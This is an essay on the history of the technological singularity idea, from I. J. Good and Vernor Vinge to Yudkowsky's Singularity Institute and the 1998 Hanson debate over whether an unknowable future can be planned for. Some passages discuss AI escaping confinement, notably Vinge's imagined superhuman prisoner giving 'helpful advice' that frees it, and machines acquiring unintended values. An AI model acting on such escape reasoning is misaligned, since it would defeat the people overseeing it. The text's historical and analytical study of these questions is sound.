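# Vinge's unknowable singularity and the attempt to design goals that would survive it

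## Superhuman intelligence as a subject, 1965 to 2001

The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the phrase "technological singularity" to mean the creation by technology of intelligence greater than human. He held that nobody could foresee the world after it. At that point, he wrote in *Technological Singularity* (1993), "our old models must be discarded". In 2001 a small American nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published a design for goals that were meant to stay intact while an AI rewrote its own program until it had passed human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the design, had learned of the Singularity from one of Vinge's books and thought Vinge was right.

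### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of runaway machine intelligence is older than Vinge's essay. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, gave the classic statement of it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would surpass people at it and could design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again.

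Most later writers say "superintelligence" where Good said "ultraintelligent machine". A superintelligence is a mind far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was not one, because it could only play chess. A superintelligence would beat the champion, find proofs that the best mathematicians had missed, and draft better contracts than the best lawyers.

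The loop in Good's argument was later also called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and uses the gain to improve it further. Ordinary software can manage the first step. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, can compile itself and run faster afterwards. But the faster compiler uses the same techniques as the slower one, so the gain comes only once. In recursive self-improvement, the change also makes the AI better at finding further changes.

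Good guessed that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. He expected the first one to run on a very large artificial neural network, which its teachers would train partly by positive and negative reinforcement, much as people raise a child. He declined to speculate about the machines that it would go on to design: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

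He made the claim about the last invention conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because people would get the method of control from the machine instead of working it out beforehand, so control would depend on the machine's willingness to share it.

Good had been more direct six years earlier. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". The 1965 paper is similarly ambivalent. It opens by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A few pages later, Good tried to estimate the machine's value. The economist C. F. Carter had valued John Maynard Keynes, as an asset to the world,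 at 100,000 million pounds or more. Good wrote that the machine would be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain". Because it would give humanity a good chance of lasting indefinitely, he was willing to value it at a million times Keynes, or a "megakeynes".

Later writers have not always quoted Good's condition that the machine be docile. Vinge quoted it in 1993 and replied that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) quoted Good's passage as the first clear statement of the singularity hypothesis, but ended the quotation just before the condition.

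### Vinge and the word "Singularity"

Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, including the novella *True Names* (1981) and the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), which won a Hugo Award. He described an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine on his web page as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He developed the idea more fully in a talk at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter.

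In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well defined, as 1/x is not at zero. Before Vinge used the word, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied it to history. In 1958 he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" past which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, the world would merely get a glut of technical riches.

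Vinge saw several ways a superhuman mind might arise. Engineers might build a superhuman computer, or a large network and its users might "wake up" together. People might also become superhuman through very close links with machines, or through biology. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Good's self-designing machine is therefore only one possible route to Vinge's Singularity. Hal Finney, a regular in the online discussions of the 1990s, recalled in a September 1998 post that he had first met the idea in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*. In the novel, people come out of suspended animation to find the Earth empty of humans. In Finney's reading, the others had disappeared because technology gave them something like telepathy and they merged into a group mind, not because of AI.

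The meaning of "singularity" later narrowed. By 2005, according to Bostrom, it often referred specifically to a prediction about self-improving AI, with radical change in a very short time. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later summary by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, treated "the Singularity" as a newer name for Good's explosion. But Good described a process by which machines might surpass people, while Vinge named an event, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence by whatever process, and added a claim about what people can know.

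### The Extropians and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Much of the early discussion of these ideas took place by e-mail. Max More and Tom Morrow, both transhumanists (people who want to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology), published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy. More's notice to subscribers, *Extropy Institute information* (1997), dates the founding of the Extropians mailing list to 1991 and lists the Extropians' goals: longer lives, greater intelligence, artificial intelligence, settlement off the planet and freedom from coercive government.

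Bostrom thought the list was perhaps the most important thing the Institute ran. He wrote that the quality of such online conversations varied, but that the best were in some respects far ahead of anything in printed books or journals. He was judging as an insider, having co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. The regulars he remembered included Finney, Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg and Alexander Chislenko. In September 1998, list members spent two weeks discussing Vinge's Singularity and whether anyone could say anything useful about what came after it.

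Yudkowsky was one of the younger people on the list. He was born in Chicago on 11 September 1979 and never attended college. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message he posted to the list four days before his nineteenth birthday, he described borrowing a collection of Vinge's stories, *True Names and Other Dangers*, from the library. On page 47 he read a sentence about history reaching a place where extrapolation breaks down. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he had found his life's work. A few months later he published an essay, "Staring into the Singularity", on the web. The Timelines website's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first version to 18 November 1996, when he was seventeen. By 1998 he thought he had got "large chunks of it wrong".

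Yudkowsky published on his own web pages and revised them as he changed his mind, so one title can cover several positions. His vocabulary also changed. In the 1990s he often called a superintelligence a "Power", a word from Vinge's fiction.

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky released *The Plan to Singularity*. He called it an "interventionist timeline", meaning that it described how to change the future rather than forecasting it. He used the word "singularitarian" for someone with this attitude, who works to bring the Singularity about. A programmer who had read Vinge and expected superhuman machines by 2030 would qualify only by working toward them, for example by giving up a job to help build one.

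Yudkowsky wanted to build a "seed AI". The surviving text of *The Plan to Singularity*, version 1.0.10, which he last modified in April 2001, describes a seed AI as a machine that starts out "dumber than human" but can redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it passes human ability. He thought the best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that worked with rules of thumb and could revise them, including the rules it used for revising. Eurisko had produced promising results in fields from game-playing to chip design, but it never came anywhere near general human ability.

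Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that nanotechnology would otherwise arrive first. He expected nanotechnology to make enormously powerful weapons possible, and feared that a war fought with them could kill everyone. Once the AI had matured, he planned only for it to enhance itself "to the level where it can decide what to do next".

### The Singularity Institute

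*The Plan to Singularity* called for a nonprofit organisation to pay for this work. Within seven months, on 27 July 2000, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In the plan, Yudkowsky had imagined volunteers writing an open-source AI architecture and an industry growing around it. On 1 September he marked large parts of the document obsolete, because he now thought that a small private team might be able to build a seed AI.

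Accounts of the Institute's first purpose differ. In its own later history, the organisation says it was founded to speed progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky recognised a problem in aligning such an AI with human values sometime between 2000 and 2003. But Timelines quotes the mission in the Institute's tax filings for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". American nonprofits submit these filings after the year they cover, so the wording may well be later than the founding. The two purposes are also compatible, since someone can want to build an AI quickly and still want it to be Friendly.

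"Friendly" with a capital F is a technical term for an AI whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, however capable it becomes. That last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose a hospital has an AI that looks for new drugs, and the AI rewrites itself a hundred times. If the first version works for the patients' good but the hundredth uses them as raw material for its own project, the AI was never Friendly. Yudkowsky developed the idea at book length in *Creating Friendly AI*, which the Institute released in 2001.

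The Institute kept its name for twelve years. In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the Institute agreed to rename itself so that people would stop confusing the two. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. MIRI's announcement adds a further reason for choosing something so plain: researchers had told the staff that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". (Some biographical notes on Yudkowsky, Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* among them, give 2001 as the founding year. The Institute began to accept donations only in April 2001, which may be where that date comes from.)

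### Dates

From 1996 onwards these mostly follow Timelines.

- **January 1983.** Vinge publishes his first piece on the Singularity, in *Omni*.
- **March 1993.** Vinge gives his NASA symposium talk.
- **November 1996.** Yudkowsky posts the first version of "Staring into the Singularity".
- **1998.** Yudkowsky publishes the first version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", on how to build a seed AI. In September the Extropians debate Vinge's claim.
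- **2000.** Yudkowsky releases *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January. He and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute on 27 July.
- **April 2001.** The Institute releases version 0.9 of *Creating Friendly AI* on the 18th.
- **June 2001.** The Institute publishes a short set of guidelines on Friendly AI on the 14th and version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* on the 15th.

### The puzzle

If the world after a Singularity is unknowable, as Vinge claimed, it is hard to give a Friendly AI a goal that will still make sense there. In 1959 Good proposed the goal of serving human beings, which a programmer can define fairly clearly for the world as it is. After a Singularity, some minds that began as human might have grown into something else, people might have merged with one another as in Vinge's novel, and there might be situations that no present-day language has a word for. The programmers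 have to write the goal before any of this happens, using the concepts they have then, for a machine that will understand the new situation far better than they ever could.

Vinge doubted that builders could put effective rules into a superhuman mind without making it less able than its rivals, but he did not think people were helpless. He wrote that they "have the freedom to establish initial conditions". But if nobody can know what lies past the Singularity, it is unclear how anyone could choose goals now that will hold there.

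## What Vinge said could not be known

Between 1983 and 1993, Vinge stated his claim in print at least three times, in slightly different words each time. The differences matter to anyone choosing goals for a superhuman machine, because a designer may still know enough to start work if Vinge meant only that the world after the Singularity would be much harder to understand than the world after earlier changes.

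### The texts

In the main passage of his 1983 *Omni* piece, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a turning point as impossible to see through as the "knotted space-time" at a black hole's centre, and the world would pass "far beyond our understanding". He added that the prospect already haunted some science-fiction writers, because they could not extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. Anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. Vinge therefore thought that superhuman minds, if people built them, would make the future unknowable, however near or distant it was.

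Writers often call Vinge's idea an event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. The event horizon claim is that people cannot foresee the world after superhuman intelligence. But Vinge's image in 1983 was of the black hole's centre, the singularity, which the Long Now Foundation distinguishes from the horizon in its account of the metaphor. Light and everything else vanish from our universe at the horizon, while at the singularity, according to the physicist Stephen Hawking, the laws of science and prediction fail. No theory lets an outside observer see what happens inside the horizon, but a better theory might give answers at the singularity, where the existing one stops giving them.

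Vinge reworked the sentence for a note in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, and Yudkowsky copied out this version for the Extropians in 1998. It no longer mentions a black hole, and it describes the singularity as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". The world still passes "beyond our understanding", but no longer "far" beyond it. The two halves of the new sentence are in tension, since someone who can apply a new model to a thing presumably understands something about it.

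In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for the NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In the *Whole Earth Review* version, printed that winter, he changed "our models" to "our old models". Taken literally, the NASA wording means discarding every model people have, while the magazine wording leaves room for new ones. He may only have been tidying the sentence, so the added adjective is weak evidence that he meant something different.

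### Strong and weak unknowability

Strong unknowability is the view that people can know nothing useful in advance about the world after the Singularity. Weak unknowability is the view that the Singularity is harder to understand than any past change, and different in kind, but that people can know some things about the world after it. For example, someone in 1993 might ask whether superhuman minds will need energy. She has no grounds for an answer under strong unknowability, but under the weak version she can say that they will, because any physical process that computes uses energy, even if she has no idea what they will do with it.

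(Vinge used "weak" and "strong" himself, but for kinds of mind. By "weak superhumanity" he meant a mind like a human one running very fast, and by "strong superhumanity" a mind that is better in some deeper way.)

Vinge's short statements mostly support strong unknowability. Examples are the *Omni* passage and his 1993 remark that science-fiction writers "felt an opaque wall across the future". In the *Wired* interview *Singular Visionary*, Kelly (1995) asked what a singularity meant for a culture, and Vinge answered that he used the word because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". The blog post *Go read some Vernor Vinge* attributes much the same view to him and concludes that what comes after the singularity is almost not worth thinking about.

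Vinge was more moderate when he wrote at greater length. In the 1993 paper he wrote that "our best guesses about the post-Singularity world" would come from thinking about strong superhumanity. He expected networks of extremely high bandwidth, minds that could exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and plenty of remaining work for minds of about human ability. Someone who held strong unknowability would have no grounds for making such guesses or for ranking some as better than others.

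Vinge's later remarks differ on how unknowable the future would be. In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, he said it would be "in some sense unknowable". In the slides for *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) called what follows the Singularity "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than previous technological advances". But two years later, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) said at the Long Now Foundation that events after the Singularity were as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm". He added that this made long-term thinking almost by definition impractical in such a future.

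That is the closest he came to saying that planning is useless. Yet according to the Foundation's summary of his talk, he also said he was not convinced AIs would exterminate humanity, because they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup. Here he was predicting what superhuman minds would choose and why. Weak unknowability fits what Vinge did in all these texts, including those where he stated the strong version.

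### Why he thought so

Vinge gave several reasons for the claim, and they concern more than one kind of ignorance. A person might be unable to know what a superhuman mind will do, what it will value, how things will turn out, or what it is like to be such a mind.

Much of his case rests on the failure of extrapolation. *True Names...And Other Dangers* (Leggiere, 1998) reproduces another note from the 1987 collection, in which Vinge recalled that he had tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology and "found myself precipitated over an abyss". Extrapolating a trend, such as the growth of computing power, means assuming that whatever produced it will go on producing it. Vinge used that trend to estimate when the Singularity would come, but he thought he could not extrapolate further because people would no longer be the inventors. He told *Locus* that "the creative impetus would not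 be from us". Past progress by human engineers gives no reason to expect the same of engineers who are not human.

This is a good objection to extrapolation, but people have other ways of thinking about the future, and Vinge used some of them himself. He reasoned from physics when he wrote that minds might live for as long as they could make the universe survive, and from economics when he wrote that unpleasant jobs would remain for minds of human ability. The breakdown of a trend is not evidence of what the new inventors will value.

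He also compared the change to the rise of humans among the animals. Animals can adapt and even invent, he wrote, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try each variation out in the world. People can run "what if's" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far from people as people are from the lower animals. The difference involves more than speed, though. Vinge asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight.

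The comparison is most convincing about actions and the reasons for them. A dog watching its owner fill in a tax return cannot work out what she is doing, and more time would not help. But it may know well that she will feed it at six and that she is fond of it. The dog can predict some of the outcomes that matter most to it. Vinge himself drew predictions from the comparison. To imagine how bad a Singularity could be, he told readers to think of the ways people treat animals, and he described human-level minds kept as components of larger ones, some used only for processing signals. He could not have drawn a worst case from the comparison if it proved that people could know nothing.

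The analogy with dogs and humans is also misleading in one respect, because dogs did not build the first humans. Vinge discussed the builders' position at the same symposium, in a panel whose transcript appears in NASA's *Vision-21* (1993). The moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself. Vinge suggested using a weaker sense of "design". He said it could not be done if designing something meant understanding it as well as one understands a cabinet or a television. But programmers of large systems were already working differently, he said. They set their tools to generate partial solutions, threw out the ones that looked poor and did more of whatever worked. He added that the makers would not understand the finished creature even if it had only human intelligence, just as parents do not fully understand their children.

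Vinge thought that builders would influence their machines, as parents influence their children. Another panellist, the virtual-reality researcher Myron Krueger, suspected that intelligent computers would cooperate unless people programmed them to compete. Vinge replied that the makers of the first successful robots would probably have a motive for making them competitive. So he thought one could predict something about the early machines' dispositions from who was paying for them. He did not say whether those dispositions would last once the machines began to redesign themselves.

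Vinge first met the problem as a writer. One of his early stories, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), is about a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence. When he tried to sell a story about a human raised above it, the editor John W. Campbell turned it down with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author who writes a smarter character from the inside has to come up with that character's thoughts. In "True Names", Vinge got round this by keeping to the human's point of view, describing the man whose mind has expanded as "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become".

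This is the best of his reasons for thinking that people cannot know what it is like to be a superhuman mind. It also applies to actions, because an author cannot supply a plan that only a cleverer person would think of. It is much weaker for outcomes, since a novelist with no medical training can write that the surgeon saved the patient even if she cannot describe a difficult operation properly. Vinge was thinking of "hard" science-fiction writers, whose job is to tell specific stories about what technology may do, and they need more detail than someone who only wants to know whether people will survive. The difficulty did not stop writers from telling these stories. By April 2005 Vinge estimated that about half of modern interstellar adventures had posthuman or transhuman characters somewhere in the background, though he thought speculation about the world after the Singularity went "beyond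 futurology into fantasy".

His last reason is about minds that merge, copy themselves and change size. He called these abilities essential features of the Singularity, and they raise a difficulty that better forecasting would not remove. If a woman promises to look after her brother, then copies herself twice, and one of the copies merges with a stranger, a person who knew every fact about this might still not know who now owes the brother anything. Vinge wrote that the new era was "simply too different" to fit the ordinary frame of good and evil, which he thought was based on the idea of "isolated, immutable minds" with only thin connections between them.

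Vinge saw a problem even with a single mind that only grew. He argued that anyone who wanted to live forever would have to grow, because a mind that stayed the same size for thousands of years would come to resemble a repeating tape loop. But he asked what fellow-feeling the enormous later mind would have for the person it had been. He told Kelly that a creature a billion times bigger than you would resemble you about as much as you resemble your zygote. He also compared a person's essence to a thimbleful of indigo dye. The dye turns a bathtub of water quite blue, and some of the blue shows even in a swimming pool, but a mind that keeps growing eventually becomes like the Atlantic, where the dye would not show.

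For someone designing goals, this is the most serious of Vinge's reasons, because it puts in doubt whom a machine built to serve human beings would be serving. The image of the dye raises a further worry, that whatever a mind starts with may thin out as it grows. But Vinge gave no argument that a growing mind must lose its original aims, and he was talking about a person's identity, which might change while some of the person's aims stayed the same.

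In the 1993 paper, Vinge wrote of the time after the singularity, "I think there _are_ notions of ethics that would apply in such an era", and he offered two "glimmerings". One was a rule for telling self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. The other was a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he remembered as Good's but could not find in print: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He admitted that most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is hard to say what a superior mind would gain by being kind.

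### Whether people can guide events

The subtitle of the 1993 paper is "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era". In the abstract, Vinge says the human era will soon end, then asks whether people can avoid this and, if not, whether events can "be guided so that we may survive". He spends much of the paper trying to answer.

Vinge thought nobody could prevent the Singularity if it was possible. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that banned such work would only ensure that someone else did it first.

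He was nearly as pessimistic about confinement. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people could keep superhuman machines behind physical barriers or rules, examine what they produced and use it safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. At that ratio, the prisoner does a year of thinking in about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge had "little doubt" that the prisoner, given a few years of his own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. His case against confinement depends on his confidence that the prisoner would escape, though he did not claim to know what the advice would be and could not describe any step of the escape.

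The other kind of confinement was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge's example was Asimov's Laws, the fictional rules that forbid Isaac Asimov's robots to harm people and require them to obey. He said that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than unrestricted ones, and that competition among people would then favour the dangerous machines. This argument is more about markets and arms races than about minds, and it doesn't show that such rules are impossible, which Vinge did not claim. He also assumed that safety means restraining a machine that would otherwise do something else. He gave no reason to think that wanting people to do well would make a machine less capable.

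Vinge still found the idea attractive. "Still, the Asimov dream is a wonderful one", he wrote, and he imagined a "willing slave" with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could satisfy every safe wish and have 99.9 per cent of its time left over. The result would be "a new universe we never really understood, but filled with benevolent gods". So he thought a world could be good for people even if they did not understand it. The *Whole Earth Review* version omits this passage and the mention of Asimov's Laws, so anyone who read the essay there would have seen only the objection to built-in rules.

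Vinge had more hope for intelligence amplification, or IA, in which people become superhuman by working ever more closely with computers. He thought this would be easier than building an AI from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making the human half. He thought that even in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed projects that researchers could start immediately, including chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and decision software that takes guidance from the user as well as giving it. He also proposed more distant projects, such as a direct link to the optic nerve that might carry a megabit a second.

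Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would offer some clearly safer approaches, but he was sure only that it deserved consideration and might give people more options. Amplifying individuals could create "a rather sinister elite", and people carry millions of years of evolved aggression. A creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon". Even these doubts assume that one can guess something about a superhuman mind's values from its origins.

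Just before discussing IA, Vinge wrote that "even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things". He thought that people, as the initiators, could set initial conditions and make things happen in ways "less inimical than others". But he added that, as with starting avalanches, it might not be clear "what the right guiding nudge really is". In this comparison, people can influence how the avalanche starts but have no way to work out where it will go.

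In annotations from 2003, Vinge was gloomier about this passage and wrote that the value of foresight might depend on how long the transition took. If it took a few hundred hours, it would be like the avalanches of the 1993 essay and very hard to plan for. If it took decades, there would be time for planning and careful experiment. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) still looked for ways people could make the bad versions of the Singularity less likely. He recommended encouraging public research on IA, so that large numbers of thoughtful people could keep up with events and offer advice.

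The Singularity Institute could therefore work on an AI's goals without rejecting Vinge, because the goals an AI starts with are clearly an initial condition. He doubted that people could tell which initial conditions were right, and that builders who tried to get them right would win the race.

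## The 1998 debate over whether unknowability rules out planning

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate about Vinge's Singularity. People had been discussing the idea for years, but Hanson complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it properly. He invited 34 people to comment, and thirteen did. The physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good were invited but did not contribute. Vinge replied to all thirteen, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list for two weeks from 6 September. In *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, Hanson (1998) passed on Vinge's warning that his university work might make his replies slow or brief. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted eight of the comments in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*.

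Participants debated how fast the change would come, how much anyone could know in advance, and whether it made sense to plan for a world that nobody could foresee.

### Hanson and Leitl

Hanson had already argued about this on the list in July with another member, Eugene Leitl. Hanson asked whether his forecasts about 2098 would be no more accurate, on average, than those of an ancestor writing in 1898. Leitl answered "Essentially, yes", assuming that 2098 came after the Singularity. In that case, a forecaster could safely rule out only what broke the laws of physics, and he did not think that ruled out much.

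Hanson replied that a forecaster can do better than her ancestor without excluding anything, as long as she gives a higher probability to whatever turns out to happen. Suppose people in 2098 can copy their minds. Someone in 1998 who gave this one chance in ten forecast poorly, but still much better than an ancestor who never thought of it.

Leitl wrote that it was dangerous to assume one could make useful forecasts across decades of dramatic growth, because it gave people the illusion that they could plan sensibly. He also held that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson answered that there was a vast range between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible. He pointed out that forecasts always get harder as the date gets further away, and that Leitl had not explained why they should suddenly get much harder after one particular date.

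### Bostrom's argument

In his comment for Hanson's debate, Bostrom complained that people used "the singularity" for at least three different things: a time of extremely fast technological development, the creation of superhuman AI, and a point beyond which nobody can predict anything, "except maybe what we can deduce directly from physics". He called this last idea Unpredictability, which is strong unknowability with an exception for physics.

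Bostrom stressed how much Unpredictability claims. It means that people do not know much about the later world and also that they cannot find out. He then argued that anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well. With one unstated step filled in, the argument is:

1. Before the Singularity, nobody can know anything about the world after it, beyond what physics implies.
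2. So nobody can anticipate how present actions will affect that world.
3. People have a reason to try to make the Singularity go well only if they can expect some present action to lead to a better world afterwards than the alternatives would.
4. So nobody has a reason to try.

To assess the argument, suppose engineers can build an AI to design A or design B. The outcome is worth $V$ if people survive the Singularity and nothing if they don't. If the probability of survival is $p_A$ under design A and $p_B$ under design B, choosing B over A raises the expected value by $(p_B - p_A) \times V$.

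If strong unknowability is true, the engineers know nothing that favours either design, so they have to use the same probability for both. Say it is 0.50. The gain from choosing B is then zero, and it stays at zero however large V is. If they spent ten years perfecting B, they wasted the ten years as far as the later world is concerned. (The figure of 0.50 is arbitrary, and any other would do if it is the same for both designs.)

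If the engineers instead have some slight reason to trust B more, and put its probability at 0.51, the gain is 0.01 × V. There were about six billion people in 1998, so if V is their survival, choosing B saves 60 million lives in expectation. The engineers still have almost no idea what the world will be like, and they think there is a 49 per cent chance of disaster even with the better design.

A planner can manage with very little knowledge, but it has to distinguish one option from another. Knowing that superhuman minds will use energy isn't enough, because they will use it under both designs. The planner also has to know which option the difference favors. If the engineers think a change to the design is as likely to lower the probability to 0.49 as to raise it to 0.51, the average is still 0.50, and they have no reason to prefer either design. Vinge's remark about not knowing the right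 nudge for an avalanche describes this position. Weak unknowability allows planning, but someone who accepts it may still lack the knowledge that planning requires.

The argument also applies only to the world after the Singularity. Someone who believed in strong unknowability might still want to delay the Singularity by ten years because she valued ten more years of ordinary life.

Bostrom thought Unpredictability was false. He was showing what would follow if it were true, not recommending inaction. His argument does not refute Unpredictability by itself, because an unwelcome conclusion can still be correct. Someone who shared Leitl's view of long-range strategy could accept every step. To refute Unpredictability, Bostrom needed examples of things people can predict, and he went on to give some.

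The argument shows how confident a person would have to be in strong unknowability before giving up. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that strong unknowability is true, and a 10 per cent chance that she can know enough to make B one percentage point safer. Her expected gain from choosing B is a tenth of 60 million lives, or six million. If strong unknowability is true, she has lost only the work she put in.

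### The track hypothesis

Bostrom thought he could make some predictions with reasonable confidence. He expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, which he suspected might not happen, he thought economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable.

Bostrom then suggested that people might be able to predict the later world in much greater detail. People will create the first superintelligences or may turn into them, so they should be able to influence what those minds value. With very advanced technology, those minds will then be able to make the world fit their values. One could therefore argue, he wrote, that to predict what happens after the Singularity we only have to work out what its creators will value.

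According to Bostrom's "track hypothesis", for each value that influential people might plausibly hold when the first superintelligence is built, there is a state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. Bostrom called such a state an attractor. Once events get onto the track to an attractor, they continue until they reach it. If the creators cared only about pleasure, for example, the superintelligence would gradually, or perhaps very quickly, arrange the matter in the colonised region into whatever structures held the most pleasure.

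Bostrom rejected the objection that a very intelligent mind would notice if it had a silly goal and choose a better one. He argued that a tendency to rebel and look for a "worthy" purpose is at most a law of human psychology, and a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build one.

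Bostrom did not expect these predictions to give people a vivid picture of the future. Even someone who knew that the universe was going to be full of pleasure might be unable to calculate which physical structures would hold the most of it, or imagine how it would feel. He accepted that posthumans might be as incomprehensible to people in this sense as people are to goldfish. But he thought that people could still predict many useful things about them. (Later work on predicting an agent's results from its goals makes a similar separation.)

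The hypothesis gives the engineers in the example a reason to favor one option. If B is more likely than A to give the AI the values its makers intended, they can justify assigning B a higher probability. Vinge had reasoned similarly about the first successful robots, but he did not say whether their dispositions would last. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence "of course" would not change its most fundamental values, but his only argument for this was a point about human psychology.

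He also assumed that the makers would usually succeed in giving the AI the values they wanted. He admitted that it might end up with unintended values by accident, but said this "presupposes that a serious mistake is made". He did not estimate how likely such a mistake was. The likelihood matters because, if intelligence does not lead a mind towards worthy goals, as in his own park-bench example, a superintelligence will not correct its makers' mistake. If the builders care about health but write a program that only measures blood pressure, a forecast based on what the builders value will pick the wrong track. There may also be no single track if several superintelligences with different values have to bargain or fight.

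### Goldfish and general minds

Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson objected that this treats intelligence as a scale on which no creature can understand anything far above it. He thought the important difference was between minds that can think abstractly and minds that can't. Goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem unable to understand anything abstract. People can already think abstractly, because they have general language, which can express a very wide range of claims.

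As support, Hanson wrote that some very stupid computers can understand almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail. Cyc, an AI project led by Eurisko's author Douglas Lenat, needed much less detailed explanations. He allowed that the best account of future minds might use concepts nobody had developed yet, but he saw little reason to think people could not learn or invent them. Researchers had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. Groups of people also understand things that none of their members understands alone.

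In July, Hanson (1998) described in *Incomprehensible Minds* how researchers might forecast future minds. They could use the many concepts that the sciences of mind already have for sorting the minds of humans, animals and computers to imagine a "zoo of possible minds". They could then work out when each type would become possible and worth building, and which types would win out in competition. Their view would fade into "a fog of possibilities", as views of the future always do. Hanson argued that anyone who believes in incomprehensible gods must believe that the world will start producing creatures nobody can now imagine before it has filled much of this zoo, and that these creatures will be the ones that matter. He admitted that he had perhaps been "seduced by the apparent generality of human language and computation abilities".

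Damien Sullivan, who also commented for the debate, made a related argument from the theory of computation. People can follow the steps of any program, given enough time and memory. An AI is a program, so Sullivan could not see how it might become something people could not understand. He wrote that "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer".

But a person can follow a program without understanding it, and may be too slow for the result to be useful. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second. A clerk who worked through its program by hand, at one position a minute, would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its play. She would then have the right move without knowing why it was good. Sullivan accepted part of this argument. He compared humans to an old processor trying to crack codes that a much faster one changed every day, so any understanding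 it reached was already obsolete.

The same difficulty affects Hanson's argument. He made a good case that people could understand a superhuman mind if someone explained it to them or they had enough time to study it. But engineers have to choose an AI's goals before any such mind exists to do the explaining. Hanson's research on the zoo of minds would help them only if it gave results in time.

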